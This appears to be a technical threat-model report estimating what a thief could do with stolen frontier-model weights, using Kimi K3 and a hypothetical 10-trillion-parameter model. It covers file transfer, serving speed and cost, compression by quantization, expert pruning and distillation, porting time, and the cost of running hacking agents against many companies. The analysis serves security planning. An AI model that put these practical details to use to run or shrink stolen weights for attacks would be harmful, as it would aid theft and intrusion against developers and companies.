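At four bits each, K3's parameters should take 1.39 TB, which is 11% less than their actual size. Part of the difference comes from the scaling number that K3 stores for every 32 four-bit weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. The rest arises because only the routed experts, the 896 that each layer chooses from, are in four-bit form. Attention, the two "shared" experts that every token passes through, and a few smaller parts keep a higher precision, according to the configuration file that Moonshot AI published with the model.

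The published dimensions imply about 2.72 trillion weights in the routed experts and 56 billion in the rest of the model. The routed experts take 1.45 TB at 4.25 bits per weight, and the other weights take 0.11 TB at 16 bits. The total of 1.56 TB matches the published size. The other weights are only 2% of the model, but they greatly affect speed because every token uses nearly all of them.

### How large closed models might be

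Outsiders have to infer the size of closed models. One approach works backwards from a model's price and speed, but profit margins, quantization and the number of users sharing a machine also affect both. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, relies instead on the facts a model has stored. A model can work out the answer to a maths problem by reasoning, but it has to have stored a fact such as the year in which a provincial university opened. Storing more facts takes more weights.

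Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest ask for facts such as the capital of Portugal, and many of the hardest ask what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li tested open-weight models of known size on these questions and fitted a straight line relating each model's score to the logarithm of its parameter count. In the current version of the paper, which uses 93 such models, ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points to the score. The same line gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. Among mixture-of-experts models, the score tracks total parameters better than active ones, so the estimate is useful for storage and memory but not much help with speed.

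The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, and the number circulated widely on Twitter. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026) re-ran Li's code and found two serious problems. Li deducted a point for each wrong answer, and the paper stated that a model's score in a tier could fall below zero, but the code rounded negative scores up to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and so made the fitted line relating score to model size flatter. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too.

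After correcting both problems, Sturgeon and Chan estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with wider error bars. They don't claim that this is the true size. They see the sixfold drop as a sign that the method is too sensitive to choices like these, though they think its underlying idea is sound.

Li has since revised the paper, dropping the deduction for wrong answers and removing 89 ambiguous questions. The new estimates are about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and about 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. These ranges are probably still too narrow, because only two of the calibration models have more than a trillion parameters. The line is also so shallow that an increase of five percentage points in a model's score doubles the estimate. Refusals lower the score and therefore the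 estimate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of the estimate for Opus 4.5, and Li thinks this is because Opus 4.8 declined more questions, not because it is smaller.

So GPT-5.5 could be smaller than K3 or several times larger. The calculations below use a hypothetical closed model with 10 trillion parameters, which is within Li's revised range and close to the original estimate. It uses the same share of its parameters per token as K3, or about 370 billion. A developer with plenty of accelerators might well choose a larger share.

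### Storing and moving the files

At four bits per weight, the hypothetical model takes up 5 TB. If its developer keeps the weights at 16 bits, it takes up 20 TB. The time needed to send a file is:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ line speed in bits per second

Over a 1-gigabit-per-second line, K3 takes about 3.5 hours to transfer, the hypothetical model takes about 11 hours at four bits, and its 16-bit version takes nearly two days. On a 100-megabit home connection, each takes ten times as long, or a day and a half for K3 and more than two weeks for the 16-bit version. A recipient could also get K3 by post, since it fits on a single 2 TB drive.

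### How fast one user gets an answer

During decode, when memory is the bottleneck, fetching the weights sets an upper limit on the speed for a single user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. To produce one token, K3 reads 16 routed experts in each of 92 layers, which together contain 48.6 billion weights, or about 26 GB at 4.25 bits per weight. It also reads the roughly 56 billion weights outside the routed experts, which take another 111 GB at 16 bits per weight, for a total of 137 GB per token. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by the developers of an inference engine, supports this estimate with an independent figure of about 72 GB for the attention weights alone.

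If a recipient compressed all of K3 to four bits, the amount would fall to 55 GB per token. The answers might get worse, because Moonshot AI presumably had a reason for leaving some parts uncompressed.

The table applies the formulas to K3 in both forms and to the hypothetical model. The 500 GB/s row assumes a well-equipped server that holds all the weights in main memory. The next row assumes a fast solid-state drive that delivers 12 GB/s.

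| | K3 as released | K3 entirely at 4 bits | 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 1.56 TB | 1.48 TB | 5 TB |
| Transfer at 1 gigabit/s | 3.5 hours | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
| Weights read per token | 137 GB | 55 GB | 187 GB |
| Speed limit at 500 GB/s | 3.6 tokens/s | 9 tokens/s | 2.7 tokens/s |
| Speed limit from the drive | 11 seconds per token | 5 seconds per token | 16 seconds per token |
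| Time to write 10 million tokens at 500 GB/s | 32 days | 13 days | 43 days |

A 500-token answer from K3 as released would take a little over two minutes on the server and about an hour and a half from the drive. In practice it would take longer because, according to Moonshot AI, K3 always reasons in writing before it answers, and the engine has to produce those tokens too. A hard maths problem of the kind Ord describes, at half a million tokens, would take a day and a half on the server and more than two months from the drive.

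A recipient can run the model faster by keeping the weights that every token uses in faster memory than the routed experts. Suppose the server also has one large accelerator with a bandwidth of 8 TB/s and enough memory for those weights, which total 111 GB. The accelerator reads them in 14 milliseconds, and the main memory delivers the 26 GB of routed experts in 52 milliseconds. This raises the limit from 3.6 tokens per second to about 15, with no loss of quality. If the experts have to stay on a drive, keeping the 111 GB in main memory cuts the time per token from 11 seconds to about two and a half.

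These speeds are upper limits, and data-centre hardware can fall well short of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that this inference engine produced 118 tokens per second for one user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators. Their combined bandwidth is about 128 TB/s, so the formula allows more than 900. At such speeds, the time goes into starting hundreds of small calculations for each token and passing results between chips. LMSYS's engine first ran K3 at 44 tokens per second and reached 113 only after 15 rounds of optimization, some of which used code from Nvidia. A recipient who ported a stolen model without such help would probably end up nearer 44, which is still faster than anyone reads. On a slow server, the actual speed should be closer to the limit, because reading the weights takes most of the time.

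The accelerators also need enough memory to hold the model. K3 barely fits in one of Nvidia's eight-accelerator B300 machines, according to vLLM, and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200 accelerators. Each B300 machine has about 2.3 TB of accelerator memory, so the hypothetical model would need three machines at four bits and nine at 16 bits, not counting memory for conversations.

### Memory for long conversations

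A long conversation also needs memory for the KV cache. In a conventional design, its size is:

cache size in bytes = tokens × layers × attention heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number

The factor of 2 counts the two sets of numbers each head stores, called keys and values. K3 has 93 layers, each with 96 heads of 128 numbers. If it used conventional attention at 16 bits, one conversation of a million tokens would need about 4.5 TB, nearly three times as much as the weights.

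Moonshot AI avoided this in two ways. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 uses a form of attention that summarises the whole conversation in a fixed-size block of numbers, which is overwritten with every new token. The other 24 layers keep a compressed record of each token. According to LMSYS, this record grows by about 27 KB per token, and the fixed blocks total roughly 430 MB. A conversation that fills K3's window of about a million tokens therefore needs 28 GB. vLLM describes an even more compact cache for K3.1 Pro.

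Long conversations also slow the model down, because the engine reads the cache along with the weights for each token. For K3 at full context length, this adds 28 GB to the 137 GB read per token, so the server's limit falls from 3.6 tokens per second to about 3. A closed model with a larger cache would slow down more, but its developer has the same reasons as Moonshot AI to keep the cache small, since it pays for the memory that each user's cache takes up.

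The savings require more complicated software. An engine can normally keep the cache for an opening that many conversations share, such as a long set of instructions, and reuse it for each one. K3 overwrites its fixed blocks as it runs, so vLLM and LMSYS had to redesign this feature to save copies of the blocks at chosen points. A recipient who runs one conversation at a time can do without the feature.

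### How much an agent reads and writes

vLLM describes agent workloads of hundreds of thousands to a million tokens. When Moonshot AI tested K3 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, it had the model condense its notes whenever a conversation reached 300,000 tokens.

A headline token count can be misleading because the agent reads most of the tokens rather than writing them. An agent might work through 100 steps, at each one writing 500 tokens, such as some reasoning and a command, and getting 4,500 tokens of output from its tools. The conversation would end at 500,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 50,000. But the software around an agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the total sent would be about 25 million tokens, 500 times as many as the model wrote.

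An engine with a working cache processes each token of that conversation only once. This is why Moonshot AI charges $0.30 per million tokens for input it has already processed, compared with $3 for new input and $15 for output.

Reading new text is faster than writing it because prefill fetches the weights once for many tokens, so the speed of arithmetic becomes the limit. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 208 billion operations for K3. The 450,000 tokens of tool output in the example would take two and a half hours on a server processor that manages 10 trillion useful operations per second, and a minute and a half on an accelerator that manages 1,000 trillion. Writing the 50,000 tokens takes four hours at 3.6 tokens per second. The whole task would therefore take six or seven hours on a server without an accelerator, which is slow but usable overnight.

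For two hundred such tasks, perhaps one for each company a criminal group wants to break into, the model would have to write 10 million tokens. Doing the tasks one after another on the same server would take 32 days of writing and about 22 days of reading. The writing would take less than a day on vLLM's 16 accelerators.

### Why sharing makes tokens cheap

A data centre does much better than these figures because each reading of the weights serves many users. In a dense model, serving a hundred users together cuts the reading per token to a hundredth. A mixture-of-experts model saves less at first as users are added, because their tokens go to different experts. The table shows the effect for K3, assuming that experts are selected evenly and independently for each token. It excludes the cache, which the engine must read separately for each user.

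| Tokens processed together | Experts needed in each layer | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 8 | 120 | 305 GB | 38 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 887 | 1,540 GB | 6 GB |
| 1,024 | 896 | 1,560 GB | 1.5 GB |

Generating a token in a batch of a thousand requires ninety times less reading from memory than generating it alone. But the provider also needs memory to cache all those users' conversations. An eight-accelerator B300 machine has about 0.7 TB left after loading K3's weights. At 100,000 tokens per conversation, that is enough for more than 200 users if each accelerator stores a different share of the cache. Usually, as LMSYS explains, each accelerator keeps a full copy of the part of the cache that grows with the conversation, and the machine then has room for only about 30 users.

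Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked accelerators, many more than are needed to hold the model. With 64, each accelerator can hold 14 of the 896 experts in each layer and process all users' tokens for those experts. This leaves much more memory for conversations, but tokens have to travel between chips in every layer, so the links must be very fast, and 64 accelerators in separate buildings would work much worse.

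Providers also have to choose between cheap tokens and fast ones. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, measured this on a coding-agent workload in August 2026 in *Running Kimi K3 on B300*. With each user getting 30 tokens per second, one accelerator handled 7,855 tokens per second, at 8 cents per million. At 200 tokens per second per user, it handled 2,027, at 31 cents per million. These counts include the tokens that the agents read, so the cost per token written is higher than these figures.

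A lone user would pay much more. At SemiAnalysis' lowest rental rate of $2.26 an hour for each accelerator, the 16 in vLLM's test would cost about $36 an hour. At 118 tokens per second, that is $85 per million tokens written, nearly six times the $15 that Moonshot AI charges its customers. The difference is substantial, but smaller than the fiftyfold one that seemed possible for RAND's half-cent estimate. The 10 million tokens would cost about $850, which a criminal group could easily afford if somebody would rent it the machines.

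Speculative decoding narrows the gap further. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. vLLM raised its single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second this way, which would lower the cost to about $27 per million tokens. The technique helps less on a slow server, because checking eight tokens can require as many experts as serving eight users, in which case the table shows that each pass would read 305 GB instead of 137. vLLM's draft model gets about 4.7 tokens accepted per pass in coding and 2.6 in creative writing, so the 500 GB/s server would go from 3.6 tokens per second to about 7.7 in coding and 4.3 in creative writing. The recipient would also need a draft model that matches the stolen one. vLLM's partners had to train theirs for K3, and a thief might not think to take the developer's.

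A recipient with many independent tasks can get some of a data centre's efficiency without any other users, because its own agents can share each pass through the weights. With 64 agents running at once, the 500 GB/s server would take 2.2 seconds per pass and write about 29 tokens per second in total. Each agent would write only one token per pass, but the writing for all 200 tasks would take four days instead of 32. The 22 days of reading would hardly shrink, because batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic. A criminal group with such a server would do best to buy an accelerator next, to do the reading. Somebody with a single long problem gains nothing from running more agents, because each token depends on the ones before it.

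## How far large models can be compressed before they get worse

In 2023, hobbyists got LLaMA to run on laptops by rounding its 16-bit weights to four bits, and the model seemed hardly worse. K3 already comes in four-bit form, so making it much smaller means rounding to two bits or one, deleting parts of the model, or training a small model to imitate it. Within weeks of K3's release, people had published two-bit, one-bit and partly deleted versions, and some of them measured how much worse the model had become.

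### Rounding in blocks

A quantization program splits the weights into small blocks and stores one shared number, the scale, for each block. It replaces every weight in the block with a small whole number, which the inference engine later multiplies by the scale. Four bits allow whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.70, the program divides it by 7 to get a scale of 0.10. A weight of 0.12 in the same block is 1.2 times the scale, which rounds to 1, so the engine will read it as 0.10.

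| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.41 | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| Four-bit code | 1 | −4 | 0 | 7 | −3 |
| Value the engine reads | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Value with two bits | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.04 | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| Value with four bits, if the block also held 2.80 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.40 |

Two bits allow only four values, which the example spaces evenly between the smallest and largest weight, so the worst error grows from 0.04 to 0.16. In the last row, one weight is unusually large, at 2.80. The scale has to rise to 0.40 to reach it, and two of the small weights become zero. With small blocks, an outlier affects only the few weights that share its scale.

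Some parts of a model also need more bits than others. *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, by the Hugging Face user GrEarl, lists how many bits each part gets in one version of K3. The routed experts get about 2.6 bits per weight. Attention and most other parts that every token passes through get 4.5, which adds little to the file size because they make up only 3% of the file. The final layer, which produces the token probabilities, gets 8.5 because no later layer can average out its errors. GrEarl also tried six possible scales for each group of 16 weights and kept the best, which cut the average rounding error by 16% without making the file larger.

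This work took 38.5 minutes on rented accelerators and cost about $8. GrEarl doesn't own a machine that can run the 929 GB result. A program can round a model's weights one part at a time without running the whole model, so a recipient who can't run a stolen model could still shrink it.

The best methods do require running it, though. If rounding changes a weight, the output changes by that error times whatever input the weight multiplies. Roughly, then:

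expected squared error in the output = sum over all weights of (rounding error)² × average (input)²

Weights that are usually multiplied by large inputs should be stored more accurately, and they can be found by feeding the model sample text and recording the inputs. AtomicChat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* describes doing this for K3 with about 180,000 tokens of prose, code and Wikipedia articles. The sample has to be varied because only a few experts process each token, so a narrow sample would leave many experts unmeasured. AtomicChat had a server with 1.5 TB of memory, too little for the 8-bit file it was compressing, so it ran the sample text through a less precise 1.2 TB version instead. A recipient short of memory could do the same.

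### K3 at two bits and below

The most detailed measurements come from *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally*, a guide by Unsloth, which makes software for running models at home. The guide reports two measures for each file. The first is how often the compressed model and the original agree on the most likely next token. The second is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. It is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score 1. K3's perplexity of 1.46 corresponds to an average probability of 69%.

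| File size | Average bits per weight | Perplexity | Same most likely token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB (lossless) | 4.5 | 1.46 | 100% |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 1.74 | 90.4% |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 2.13 | 84.1% |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 2.36 | 81.2% |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 2.58 | 78.9% |

The smallest of these gives the correct token an average probability of 39%. That is a large loss, though Unsloth calls the model "surprisingly usable" and recommends this size.

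Size alone is a poor guide to quality. Unsloth tested another publisher's 619 GB version and got a perplexity of 54.6, or an average probability under 2% for the correct next token, which means the model is broken. That publisher's 725 GB version did even worse, at 96. Unsloth has an obvious interest in this comparison and doesn't name the competitor. AtomicChat's 1,197 GB version matches the original on 87.7% of tokens, hardly better than its 769 GB version at 87.2%. AtomicChat used the larger version to process the sample text, so that version presumably didn't benefit from the results.

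AtomicChat's smallest version, at 590 GB, reaches 78.7% agreement, almost exactly what Unsloth reports for a file of that size. AtomicChat warns against comparing different publishers' results, because each publisher uses its own test text and reference model. Still, two groups got about the same result separately, so the figure probably isn't a fluke of one group's test.

### A good score from a different model

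The smallest complete version of K3 takes up 330 GB, slightly less than one bit per weight. Its uploader, vcruz305, reports in *Kimi-K3-GGUF* that it still contains every expert and matches the full model's scores of 94.5% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and 95% on grade-school maths. Its score drops from 96% to 92.5% on AIME, a hard school maths competition, and from 85% to 79.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Yet it matches the full model on only 73.7% of tokens.

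These figures come from the uploader, vcruz305, who had not explained the method on the page as of its last update in August 2026. But they don't contradict each other. Token agreement treats every difference alike, so swapping "large" for "big" counts as much as getting a digit wrong. Even the uncompressed K3 would not repeat itself word for word, because the recommended settings choose tokens with some randomness. HumanEval only checks whether the finished program works, and a model that reasons in writing can reach a working program by a different route, or notice and correct a mistake along the way. Most HumanEval problems are also easy for K3, so it could lose a good deal of ability before it started failing them.

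Thinking for longer helps less on MMLU because it can't bring back a fact the model has lost, which may be why this score fell the most.

Neither measure is a good guide to how well a compressed model works as an agent. The agent in the previous section wrote 50,000 tokens in one task. At 73.7% agreement, the compressed model's top-ranked token would differ at about 13,000 of those positions. Even if nearly all of those differences were harmless, the rest could still make the task fail. If a task requires 100 steps in a row to go right, an agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task less than 5% of the time. A short benchmark could easily miss a difference of two percentage points per step. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests because they can retry, so the outcome depends on how many mistakes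 an agent can make and still complete the task.

### Hard problems and long tasks

Tests of long reasoning show more damage than HumanEval does. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) used a common method called GPTQ to round the weights of two Qwen3 models from 16 bits to two. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) compressed the experts in Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter predecessor of K3, from 4.5 bits per weight to 2.75 by setting half of their weights to zero and rounding the others. MATH-500 is a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

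| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, 2 bits | 92.4% → 17.2% | 59.1% → 17.2% | not reported |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, 2 bits | 93.0% → 65.0% | 66.2% → 42.9% | 70.0% → 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion, 2.75 bits | 96.4% → 96.3% | 89.5% → 76.5% | 95.7% → 84.7% |

The larger Qwen3 model lost only 2.5 points on grade-school maths, so that test alone would have made the compression look nearly harmless. Larger models seem to tolerate rounding better, though Kimi K2.5 also kept more bits per weight and was compressed with a more careful method. If that trend continues, K3 should hold up better than Qwen3. A loss of 3.5 points on AIME at one bit still looks surprisingly small compared with Kimi K2.5's loss of 11 at nearly three bits, so others should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

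The two-bit Qwen3 models often failed by repeating their reasoning. Some never reached an answer, while others found one and kept rechecking it until they ran out of tokens. In the group of tests where this was common, the average length of the reasoning grew from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200. The two-bit models needed less time per token but took more than four times as long overall as the originals. A recipient who compresses stolen weights for speed could therefore get answers more slowly.

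Alimaskina and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a program that detected loops. When it found one, it accepted the model's answer if the model had already given one, and otherwise reran the problem on the 16-bit model. This raised the smaller model's MATH-500 score from 17.2% to 74.2%. Somebody who compressed a stolen model because the original wouldn't fit in memory could still detect loops and accept answers already given, but couldn't rerun the other problems on the original.

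Most of the published evidence on agents concerns four-bit versions of models with at most 35 billion parameters. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that resolve customers' problems by calling software tools. In the worst case, compressing a Gemma model from 16 bits to four barely changed its success rate, which fell from 66.7% to 65.4%. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have nearly doubled, from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark permits ten failed calls per task, and the agent usually recovered within that limit. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with a limit of two, the four-bit agent fell 17 points behind the 16-bit one.

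Compression harmed some models more than others. Qwen models that rarely invented tools at 16 bits still rarely did so at four bits, and nearly all of the Gemma model's extra errors were of kinds it already made. Compression seems to magnify a model's existing weaknesses. This could matter a good deal to a criminal using an agent to break into a network, where a failed command may set off an alarm. It would matter less to someone using the same agent to write software at home, who can let it fail repeatedly.

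Other agent studies also find changes that final scores don't show. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in four-bit coding agents, but one agent went from solving 17 problems at the first attempt to solving none, and made up the difference by running and revising its code. Dong and colleagues (2025) measured drops of 1% to 3% in tool use but 10% to 15% in realistic applications, as summarised in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026).

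Such results depend heavily on the test, so no single percentage can describe how compression affects an agent's performance. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), an 8-bit Llama model recovered from tool failures 28 percentage points more often than its 4-bit version, but 15 points less often under stricter rules for reading the output.

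### Removing experts

Deleting some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model also saves memory. The engine still uses the same number of experts for each token, chosen from those that remain, so the amount of computation stays the same.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, introduced the method that most people now use. It runs sample text through the model and scores each expert as follows:

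expert's score = average of (weight the model gives the expert × size of the expert's output), over the tokens that use it

The method removes the experts with the lowest scores. It averages each expert's score only over the tokens that use that expert, which protects specialized experts that the model rarely uses but relies on heavily when it does.

Lasby and colleagues deleted half of the experts in Kimi K2, another trillion-parameter model. The model stayed about as good at programming but got worse at much else. Its average on short coding problems went from 63.1% to 62.4%, and its score on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real software faults, rose slightly from 55.4% to 57.6%. Its score fell from 35.5% to 16.4% in conversations that required several rounds of tool calls, and from 78.0% to 64.3% on multiple-choice questions.

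The abilities a model keeps depend largely on the sample text used to choose which experts to delete. When Lasby and colleagues used general web pages instead of programming examples, several of the models they tested could no longer write working code at all. *Kimi-K3-REAP-224experts*, by the Hugging Face user runrunway, is a 475 GB version of K3 with three-quarters of its experts deleted, chosen using text that was over 99% English. When asked for a short story in Chinese, it wrote a heading and then repeated one character about 2,400 times, although its English reasoning about the task stayed coherent. It can write working English-language code, but sometimes makes a file worse with each attempt to repair it. runrunway ran no benchmarks and advises people who want a usable model to choose a different one.

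Someone who steals a model for one purpose may not mind if compression weakens its other abilities. For example, a gang that wants a model for hacking in English doesn't need it to write Chinese poetry. prometheusAIR's *Kimi-K3-REAP55-GGUF* is a version of K3 compressed using sample text drawn mostly from code, technical English and tool use. It drops 55% of the experts and rounds the rest to about two bits, which shrinks K3 to 343 GB. It found a planted fact in 15 out of 15 long documents, but that test mainly checks retrieval, and prometheusAIR hasn't published any standard benchmark scores.

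Better ways of choosing which experts to remove may reduce the damage. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, score pairs of experts as well as individual ones, because some experts work well only together. With 40% to 50% of the experts removed, their method scored up to 6.1 points higher on agentic coding than Lasby and colleagues' method.

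Merging similar experts scores about as well on benchmarks as deleting experts, but it works much worse in use. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared the two methods on a web-hosting company's own tasks after each had cut the number of experts by a quarter. Deletion kept 93.6% of one model's quality at writing text and merging kept 62.5%, although the two compressed versions scored within a point of each other on benchmarks.

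### Why newer models have less to give up

The first few halvings of a model's numerical precision provide most of the memory savings that are possible with little loss of quality. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose memory requirement fell from 646 GB to 370 GB when its developers reduced its precision from 8 bits to 4. The model kept 99.0% of its average score. A model that starts at 16 bits can shrink by even more.

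Moonshot AI made these savings on K3 through quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that they can be adjusted until the rounded model works well. The four-bit weights are therefore the final version of the model, not a compressed copy of a more accurate one. AtomicChat converted them to 8 bits as a first step towards making smaller versions, and the resulting 2,955 GB file was nearly twice as large but no more accurate. Compressing the weights below four bits has to discard detail that the model learned to use.

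It is unknown whether closed developers train their models this way, but they have a strong reason to, because smaller weights are cheaper to serve. If the hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model were still at 16 bits per parameter, a thief could probably compress it to four bits, or about 5 TB, with little loss of quality. It would take up 3.1 TB at the average precision of Unsloth's 861 GB file and 2.1 TB at that of the 594 GB file. Even a method as aggressive as vcruz305's would leave 1.2 TB, which still requires a large server.

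### Training a smaller model instead

Distillation can go much further, because the result can be any size. The large model, called the teacher, writes answers to many questions, and a small model, called the student, trains on them until it responds similarly. In the best-known example, from January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its 671-billion-parameter model R1. A student with 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%.

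Developers also distil models into others of the same size. Moonshot AI trained nine specialist versions of K3 and then used them as teachers for the final model.

Student models learn reasoning habits well from their teachers, so they mostly lose knowledge. Based on the line Li fitted to scores on obscure facts, a student one-twentieth of its teacher's size would score about 21 points lower, however well it was taught. That is a serious loss for someone who stole a model for its rare technical knowledge, but less so for someone who wants competent code.

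Distillation can also partly repair a model damaged by compression. *Right On Q* (2026) starts with a small Qwen3 model that averages 67.6% across nine benchmarks. Compressing it to two bits with GPTQ cuts that average to 2.5%. Retraining the two-bit version on reasoning that the model itself had generated raises the average to 45.2%. The recovery is much weaker on AIME, where the original scored 41.9% and the retrained version 10.4%.

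Before training the student, a recipient has to run the teacher extensively to generate answers. If 800,000 answers average 5,000 tokens, the teacher must generate 4 billion tokens. The main-memory server from the previous section, which generates a total of 29 tokens per second across 64 agents, would need more than four years. Lee and colleagues got about 2,100 tokens per second from Kimi K2.5 on eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. At that rate the job would take 22 days, though their test used short answers, so long reasoning would probably take longer. The recipient then needs accelerators to train the student, but far fewer than it took to train the teacher.

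Distillation doesn't help people who lack the hardware to run the stolen model, unless somebody else does it for them. A state or a well-funded company could make a good small model in a few weeks and pass it on, and its recipients would need only a home computer to run it. Anyone with access to a model already on sale can do much the same with its answers, as Anthropic accused Chinese firms of doing with Claude. Stolen weights let a recipient distill a model without the developer watching, including models the developer has never released.

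## How long open-source tools take to run new large models

Before anyone can query or distill a model with an unfamiliar architecture, somebody has to write a port. Open-weight releases give some idea of how long that takes. The model usually runs first in a fork, a modified copy of an engine that anyone can publish. Official support comes later, when the engine's maintainers accept the code into the main version and users receive it in an update.

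| Model | Weights published | First run by outsiders | First llama.cpp fork | Official llama.cpp support | Developer's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | September 2025, in vLLM (experimental version) | Not known | Late May 2026 | Published code and a report |
| DeepSeek V4 | 24 April 2026 | Same day, in vLLM and SGLang | May 2026 or earlier | Between 10 June and 2 August 2026 | Published code and a report, and probably gave vLLM early details |
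| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Same day, in vLLM and SGLang | 28 July 2026 or earlier | Between 28 July and 8 September 2026 | Shared the architecture early and wrote the first vLLM port |

Engines built for data centres ran these models almost immediately after their release. llama.cpp, which matters most to people without a data centre, took from a day to several months to support them.

### Kimi K3

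K3 worked in vLLM on release day, but this does not show how long the port took, because it was nearly finished by then. In a preview on 22 July, vLLM (2026) explained that Moonshot AI had shared the architecture in advance and contributed the first version of the port. Nvidia and AMD wrote code for their own accelerators, and a few approved partners were already testing the whole system. vLLM's developers had also asked Moonshot AI to leave a gap between announcing K3 and publishing the weights, which gave them a fixed model to work on. They note that release-day support rarely comes from one change written after an announcement.

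K3 ran accurately in vLLM, scoring 93.9% on GPQA Diamond against 93.5% in the benchmark table in Unsloth's guide. But the version of vLLM that supported K3 was awkward to install. It was available only as a Docker image, a package containing a program and the exact versions of everything it depends on, and vLLM's recipe for K3 still required a special image in mid-August. K3 also occasionally wrote tool calls in a form that vLLM couldn't interpret, so vLLM advised people running agents to check each call and retry.

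Volunteers wrote the llama.cpp port. By 28 July, one of them, pwilkin, had published a fork that handled text, and GrEarl had remade a two-bit version of K3 to work with it. The same day, another user reported running that version on eight B200 accelerators rented from Amazon. It answered factual questions sensibly and wrote valid tool calls at about 17.5 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. vLLM reached 111 tokens per second on eight newer accelerators, so the early port was perhaps six times slower.

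The first attempts had serious faults. GrEarl's original 939 GiB upload could not load because it lacked the model's settings and vocabulary, and many of the names inside the files were too long for llama.cpp. GrEarl had to regenerate every file. As of 28 July, the fork also crashed on machines without an accelerator, which ruled out the cheapest way to run K3, on a server that holds all the weights in main memory. Unsloth soon published its own fork with image support and some bug fixes. Its guide includes instructions for running without an accelerator, so somebody had presumably fixed the crash.

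The volunteers got K3 running this quickly partly because they had already done the hardest work. In early 2026, llama.cpp had added support for Kimi Linear, a much smaller Moonshot AI model with the same main type of attention. The maintainers then took up to six weeks to accept K3 support into the official version. 0dev's *llama.cpp Release b10853 Adds Recurrent-State Rollback Support for Kimi-K3*, an automated digest, reports that developers were refining that support by 8 September.

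They also relied on Moonshot AI's published code for details they couldn't get from the weights. For example, K3's files store 128 numbers for one part of the attention in each layer, but the model uses only the first 96. One constant was missing from the configuration file, and GrEarl found its value in the code. Most models come with a chat template as a short text file, but K3's is a Python program. Volunteers translated it into the usual format, and GrEarl checked the translation on 28 sample conversations. Its output matched that of Moonshot AI's program exactly on all of them. A recipient who had only the weights and the tokenizer would not have that program to translate or check against.

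### K3 on sixteen older accelerators

Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more linked accelerators for K3. At the end of July, the Hugging Face user local0state (2026) got it running on 16, using two machines with eight Nvidia H200s each. The H200 is one generation older than the hardware most K3 instructions are written for.

vLLM failed. Divided among 16 accelerators, the weights should have taken up about 98 GB of each one's 141 GB. They took up 130 GB, and the little memory left over would have limited conversations to about 22,000 tokens. Spreading the model over 32 accelerators should have halved the load, but it fell only to 127 GB. local0state concluded that vLLM was copying a large part of the model onto every accelerator instead of dividing it. Another way of splitting the model kept the load to 47 GB but crashed before it produced any text.

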